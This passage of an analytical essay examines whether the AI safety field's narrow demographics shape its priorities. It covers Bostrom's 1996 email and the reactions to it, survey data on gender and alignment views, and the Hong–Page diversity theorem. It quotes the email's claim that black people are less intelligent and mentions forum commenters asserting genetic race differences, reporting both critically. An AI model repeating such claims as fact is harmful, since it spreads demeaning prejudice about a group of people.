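Insiders usually defend their priorities with forecasts. One commenter in the forum discussion described a Bay Area cluster whose members typically expect transformative AI within 5 to 15 years, put the chance of an AI takeover at 5% to 70% and are "fairly cosmopolitan" in their altruism. Even a 5% chance of a takeover that kills all eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so someone who accepts that estimate could rank takeover above biased software without caring less about the people the software harms. But the forecasts come from the same narrow group, so they cannot prove that its makeup had no influence.

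The field has neglected present harms, but mostly because of its purpose. Nobody seems to have compared how men and women in the field, or its white and non-white members, rank present harms against future ones, so the link between this neglect and the field's demographic makeup is a conjecture.

### Bostrom's email about race and intelligence

In 1996 Nick Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student in London, wrote in a thread on the Extropians' list about offensive ways of communicating that he had always liked an "uncompromisingly objective" way of speaking. His example was "Blacks are more stupid than whites", which he said he liked and thought was true.

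Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, a report in an Oxford student newspaper, quotes much of the rest of the email. Bostrom wrote that black people probably had a lower average IQ than humanity in general, though he might be wrong about the facts. He denied disliking black people or thinking it fair to treat them badly. He added that most people would hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, which he spelled out using a racial slur. He ended with a tactical point, that people on the list might appreciate such bluntness, but with outsiders it could be ineffective and damage the speaker.

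The email resurfaced in January 2023. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Émile Torres had found it, and that Bostrom published it himself when he learned it was about to come out. In *Apology for an Old Email*, dated 9 January, Bostrom called the email disgusting, said it did not represent his views "then or now" and recalled apologising for it within 24 hours of sending it.

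He also wrote that unequal access to education, nutrients and healthcare was unfair and sometimes caused disparities in cognitive capacity. He left it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genes also contributed to differences between groups. He did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favoured giving parents wide choice in genetic screening, including for some uses that would count as enhancement.

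Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics motivated longtermism. Vice connected both documents with Bostrom's concern about "dysgenic pressures", the idea that a population's inherited abilities may decline because less able people have more children. Cherwell noted that the email does not appear to mention eugenics.

Oxford condemned the views at once, and on 13 January its Faculty of Philosophy affirmed its members' academic freedom but rejected both what Bostrom had written and how he had put it. The university suspended him during an investigation and barred him from contacting colleagues. Bostrom later added a passage to his apology saying that in August the university told him it did not consider him a racist and accepted the apology as sincere.

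The Future of Humanity Institute closed eight months later, but its closing statement dates the faculty's freeze on hiring and fundraising to 2020, before the controversy over the email. Bostrom told Ough that he had asked the university whether the email contributed to the closure and was told it had not. Staff were trying to save the institute during the months when its director could not speak to them, so the suspension can hardly have helped.

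Effective altruists disagreed in public. The Centre for Effective Altruism posted a one-paragraph statement that opened with its belief that "all people count equally" and condemned Bostrom's words as reprehensible. Oliver Habryka, whose team had taken over LessWrong in 2017, replied that this was not a core belief of effective altruism, since common ways of valuing health benefits favour the young over the old. Others thought the phrase obviously meant that one person's wellbeing matters as much as another's. Some objected to the centre disowning a founding figure so abruptly. The centre later said that it had drafted the paragraph as a quote for journalists, that posting it on the forum had been a mistake, and that it had not meant to imply that Bostrom thought people counted unequally.

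In *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, one effective altruist argued that the email was evidence of bad reasoning as well as bad manners. She wrote that anyone wilfully disengaged from empathy will have "a massive blindspot" and will probably be badly wrong. She cited the roughly 60,000 sterilisations carried out under American eugenics programmes, and evidence that culture affects IQ scores and that environment explains group differences in attainment much better than genes do.

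A Nigerian member living in Britain replied that his opinion of Bostrom had risen slightly, because Bostrom had not pretended to hold more acceptable views, though he thought the email itself was bad. Another member answered that such talk hurts black effective altruists and reduces the movement's influence. A few commenters asserted genetic differences between races as fact, and one wanted aid policy to take them into account.

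One email is good evidence about its sender but much weaker evidence about the other people on the list. Around 2,000 people posted to the Extropians' list over some eight years. If only one in 1,000 of them would ever write something like this, there would still be an 86% chance that the archive contained at least one such person. Anyone searching an unmoderated archive for the worst message will therefore probably find a shocking one. Bostrom went on to co-found the World Transhumanist Association and direct the institute at Oxford, which makes his email matter more, but it is still mainly evidence about him. The best evidence it offers about the community is that he expected other subscribers to like his style.

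The reactions in 2023 are better evidence about effective altruism today. They show official condemnation, sincere disagreement over the apology and a minority willing to defend claims about genes, but not how large that minority is. One forum member pointed out that most of the commenters making such claims had little history on the site. According to the commenter who described the Bay Area cluster, most of the people closest to AI safety do not post on the forum, so it under-represents them. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI safety workers about race and intelligence.

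It is fair to conclude that some people around the field have tolerated such claims and that its institutions have rejected them. Nobody has shown that the claims affected AI research. An effect on recruitment is more plausible. Deborah Ogunnoiki, a black student at Oxford, told Cherwell it terrified her that someone who could have taught her would suggest her race made her less intelligent. Students who feel that way have a reason to avoid the places where AI safety recruits.

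### Values from a few rich countries

In the 2020 EA Survey, 69% of respondents lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Australia or Canada, down from 78% two years earlier. Cremer and Kemp worry that such a group's idea of a good future, which emphasizes technological maturity, would not appeal to most of humanity.

Yet the movement's most distinctive value, that distance is no reason to count someone for less, is unusual in the countries its members come from. Most people anywhere think it right to help their compatriots first. The effective altruists who argued over the Centre for Effective Altruism's statement broadly accepted this value, though they disagreed about whether different minds could count for different amounts.

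Both groups in AE Studio's surveys also scored low on traditionalism, which covers respect for authority, loyalty and social stability, and hardly any respondents called themselves conservative. AE Studio warned that this could cause problems as policy advocacy becomes a larger part of the field's work. People who value tradition and authority are common in rich and poor countries alike, so the field could recruit many more secular computer scientists from Nairobi or São Paulo and still have few people with those values.

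There is some direct evidence that researchers' values and temperament correlate with their technical opinions. AE Studio trained a simple program to predict respondents' views on alignment from their personality and moral scores, and it did significantly better than chance. A person's self-control score was the best predictor of how promising they found methods for controlling AI. Respondents who more readily chose a smaller sum now over a larger one later were also keener on theoretical work. That correlation was 0.19, so the trait accounts for under 4% of the variation in enthusiasm for theory. With so many questions to compare, chance alone would produce a few results of that size.

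Evidence about differences between countries is weaker still. AE Studio reported that alignment researchers in cities answered one question differently from those elsewhere, but it published no comparison of countries. A commenter on the survey suggested that cultures might differ over what to focus on, and that international policy would work better if researchers could anticipate how people elsewhere would react. Both ideas are reasonable but untested. There is good evidence that people in the field hold similar values, but country of residence is a poor measure of that similarity.

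### Alignment as a problem of control

The last criticism is that a field full of engineers treats alignment as an engineering problem, in which people design a machine and keep control of it. Another view is that people and AI systems will have to live alongside one another, and that alignment is partly a problem of law, psychology and politics.

AE Studio's alignment survey provides direct evidence about gender. The women surveyed were slightly less likely than the men to think of alignment as fundamentally about control rather than coexistence, more likely to want the field to be multidisciplinary, and slightly less likely to think that an alignment researcher needs a background in computing, mathematics, physics or engineering. AE Studio thought these differences were meaningful enough to justify recruiting more women.

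Among the 719 MATS applicants, men leaned most towards mechanistic interpretability and women towards governance. Women also leaned towards cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can work together. MATS thought this matched AE Studio's finding about coexistence.

AE Studio's sample contained only about a dozen women. Even in a random sample of that size, if half the women agreed with a statement, the true share among women in the field could be anywhere from about 22% to 78%. AE Studio gave no significance tests for these differences in its text. It could also compare men and women on dozens of answers, so a few gaps would have appeared by chance. MATS had data on far more women, but its applicants had not yet become researchers.

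Academic background could explain the whole pattern. MATS suggested that men lean towards interpretability because they are about 80% of people in software engineering and physics, and that women lean towards governance because they are about 60% of people in the humanities. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of applicants with humanities degrees and 20% of those with computing degrees choose governance, regardless of sex. If half the women and a fifth of the men studied humanities, and the rest studied computing, 40% of the women and 28% of the men would choose governance, a 12-point gap due entirely to their degrees. Neither AE Studio nor MATS published a comparison of men and women with the same training.

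Even if the differences are real, they are too small for a change in the sex ratio to shift overall opinion much. If 60% of men and 45% of women in the field favoured the control view, reducing men's share of the field from 90% to 70% would lower support only from 58.5% to 55.5%. New members can still influence the field in other ways, because a single researcher can start a new line of work.

Many men already share the criticism. More than 55% of AE Studio's alignment respondents agreed that the field should be more multidisciplinary, but they had expected their colleagues to be lukewarm about it. Several asked in free-text answers for cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists, and some described the community as insular and too influenced by a few leading thinkers. If most people, men or women, privately want a change but assume that others do not, the change may never happen.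 AE Studio promotes neglected approaches to alignment, so it had reason to welcome these answers, but it also published its anonymised data for others to check.

The evidence for this blind spot is better than for the other three, but still thin. It suggests that people with different training would frame the problem differently, but it doesn't show whether their framing would be more accurate.

### The theorem about diverse groups

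Cremer and Kemp appealed to a general argument that diverse groups solve problems better. The argument comes from Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), which used a mathematical model to compare randomly chosen teams with teams of the best individuals.

In the model, a problem is a set of possible solutions, and everyone agrees on how good each one is. A solver starts at one solution, looks for a better one by a fixed method, and stops when that method finds none. In a team, when one member gets stuck, another continues from the same solution, until nobody can improve it.

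The result that a random team outperforms a team of the best individual solvers depends on several conditions. Every solver must sometimes fail to find the best solution, and one solver must be better on average than all the others. Wherever a team gets stuck short of the best solution, someone in the population must be able to improve on it. The pool must be large enough to contain many copies of the best solver, and the team must be large enough to include a mix of solvers.

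The table gives a small example with four solutions and two methods.

| Starting solution | Worth | Worth after method A | Worth after method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| X | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Y | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Z | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Average | 25 | 37.5 | 27.5 |

Method A is much better overall but gets stuck at Y. Suppose a pool has thousands of solvers, half using each method. The three best all use method A, so together they average 37.5, the same as one of them alone. Three solvers picked at random include both methods three-quarters of the time, and a mixed team always reaches 40. Including the teams that use only one method, random teams of three average 38.1, slightly more than the best three. Random pairs average only 36.3, which is below 37.5, because half of them use a single method.

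The example also shows why mathematicians have objected. The top team loses because it consists of copies. If the pool held one solver of each kind, the best two would be an A and a B, and they would reach 40 every time. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson called Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed" and their paper an example of the misuse of mathematics. A later critique, *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), gives counterexamples in which the result fails when one of its conditions is dropped. It then changes the assumptions to allow what it considers a fair comparison and derives the opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity. It also disputes how Hélène Landemore, whose definition of an elite Cremer and Kemp borrowed, used the result to defend democracy.

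Hong and Page also ran computer simulations. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) repeated them in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

People have cited the theorem to argue for recruiting under-represented groups into computer science. But according to *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, a University of Michigan news release about the study, "diversity" meant different ways of representing and attacking problems, not necessarily differences of race, gender or age. A man and a woman with the same degree may approach a problem the same way, while two men, one trained in law and the other in physics, may not.

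The model also fits AI safety badly because it assumes that solvers agree on what every solution is worth and can recognise an improvement. Researchers cannot yet check whether a method would keep a superintelligent system safe, and the critics' deepest disagreement with the field is about which futures are worth having. Adding people with other values to a team can create disagreements that problem-solvers could not resolve by taking turns to improve a solution.

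A related result, the Diversity Prediction Theorem, concerns forecasts, which matter a great deal in this field. The squared error of a group's average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their forecasts around that average. Suppose an event is ten years away and two people predict six and eight years. Their average forecast is seven, with a squared error of 9, which equals their average squared error of 10 minus a spread of 1. If someone who predicts 22 replaces the second forecaster, the spread rises to 64, but the average squared error rises to 80, so the group's squared error grows to 16. Variety helps only if the newcomers' mistakes cancel those of the people already there.

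Studies of real people give mixed support. In a 2011 study of more than 2,000 people making guesses, the average guess of a random group of over 40 was better than the best quarter of individual guesses. But research teams rarely work by averaging many separate estimates. Meta-analyses of workplace teams have generally found that differences in members' sex, race or age have almost no relationship with performance on average, while differences in expertise have a small positive one. If that holds for AI safety, bringing in other disciplines would probably improve the work more than changing the sex ratio among people with the same training. Fairness to those kept out is a separate reason to change the sex ratio.

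### A risk that others ignored

Defenders of the early transhumanists can argue that the blind spot belonged to better-balanced institutions, which did not take dangerous AI seriously when this small and odd group did. Leading researchers such as Bengio and Hinton later came to share the group's concern.

Ough's history of the Future of Humanity Institute supports much of this. Bostrom told Ough that he had hired for "brainpower especially" and for a willingness to work where no clear method existed yet. One of his first researchers was Anders Sandberg, a fellow Extropian. The institute's staff chose neglected subjects, showed that progress was possible and moved on once others had taken them up. Jan Leike, who spent some time there, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's ratings of its answers. Companies now use it in every major language model.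 The institute's biological threats team was drawing attention to an epidemic in Wuhan before most countries locked down.

These remembered successes need weighing against the group's other warnings. In 2001 Bostrom named nanotechnology alongside machine intelligence as a danger to humanity's future, and a 2008 book he co-edited covered an advanced form of it among other threats. Nanotechnology has caused no catastrophe so far. A group that worries early about many things will be early about some that turn out to matter. The group was also not the first to worry about AI, since Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that machines could outgrow human control.

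Nothing in Ough's account suggests that being male or libertarian helped the institute's researchers notice AI. They stood out for their interest in remote possibilities and their protection from normal academic pressures, with no teaching duties and less and less need to publish in journals. Their similar views may have helped them persist, because people who share unusual premises can work on the consequences without having to keep defending the premises.

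The best argument for the early group is compatible with Hong and Page's model. If most academics in the 1990s approached problems in the same way and the transhumanists used a different method, society gained variety from them even though the group had little variety inside it. This defence was strongest when the group was marginal. Now that governments take advice from people it influenced, the group's own habits of thought risk getting stuck on a solution that could be improved, and outsiders may be the only people able to move it on.

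### A test of the makeup argument

A large survey could settle whether men and women in the field see alignment differently. It would need about 170 men and 170 women to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 60% and 45% support at the usual significance level. There may not be that many women in technical AI safety, but 430 applied to MATS for summer 2026. The organisers would need to choose the questions in advance. They would also need to compare men and women with the same degree, which would require a larger sample, and comparing countries would require a larger one still.

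Differences of opinion would not show which opinions were better. To test that, researchers could randomly assign people to teams, give every team the same AI system with 20 flaws planted in it, including some that harm minorities, and count the flaws each team found. Some teams would have members of the same sex and discipline, others would be mixed, and both kinds would have equal technical skill. If the standard deviation of team scores were about three flaws, detecting an average advantage of one and a half flaws would take roughly 63 teams of each kind, or about 500 people in groups of four. A fellowship the size of MATS could build this into its application process.

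Such a trial would cover only errors that someone can check. To test the complaint about values, pollsters could ask random samples of people in many countries whether Bostrom was right to count a billion years of life without much new technology as a catastrophe, alongside nuclear extinction. Asking AI safety workers the same question would show how much their judgement differs from other people's, and whether opinions differ more between countries or between the field and the public in the workers' own countries.
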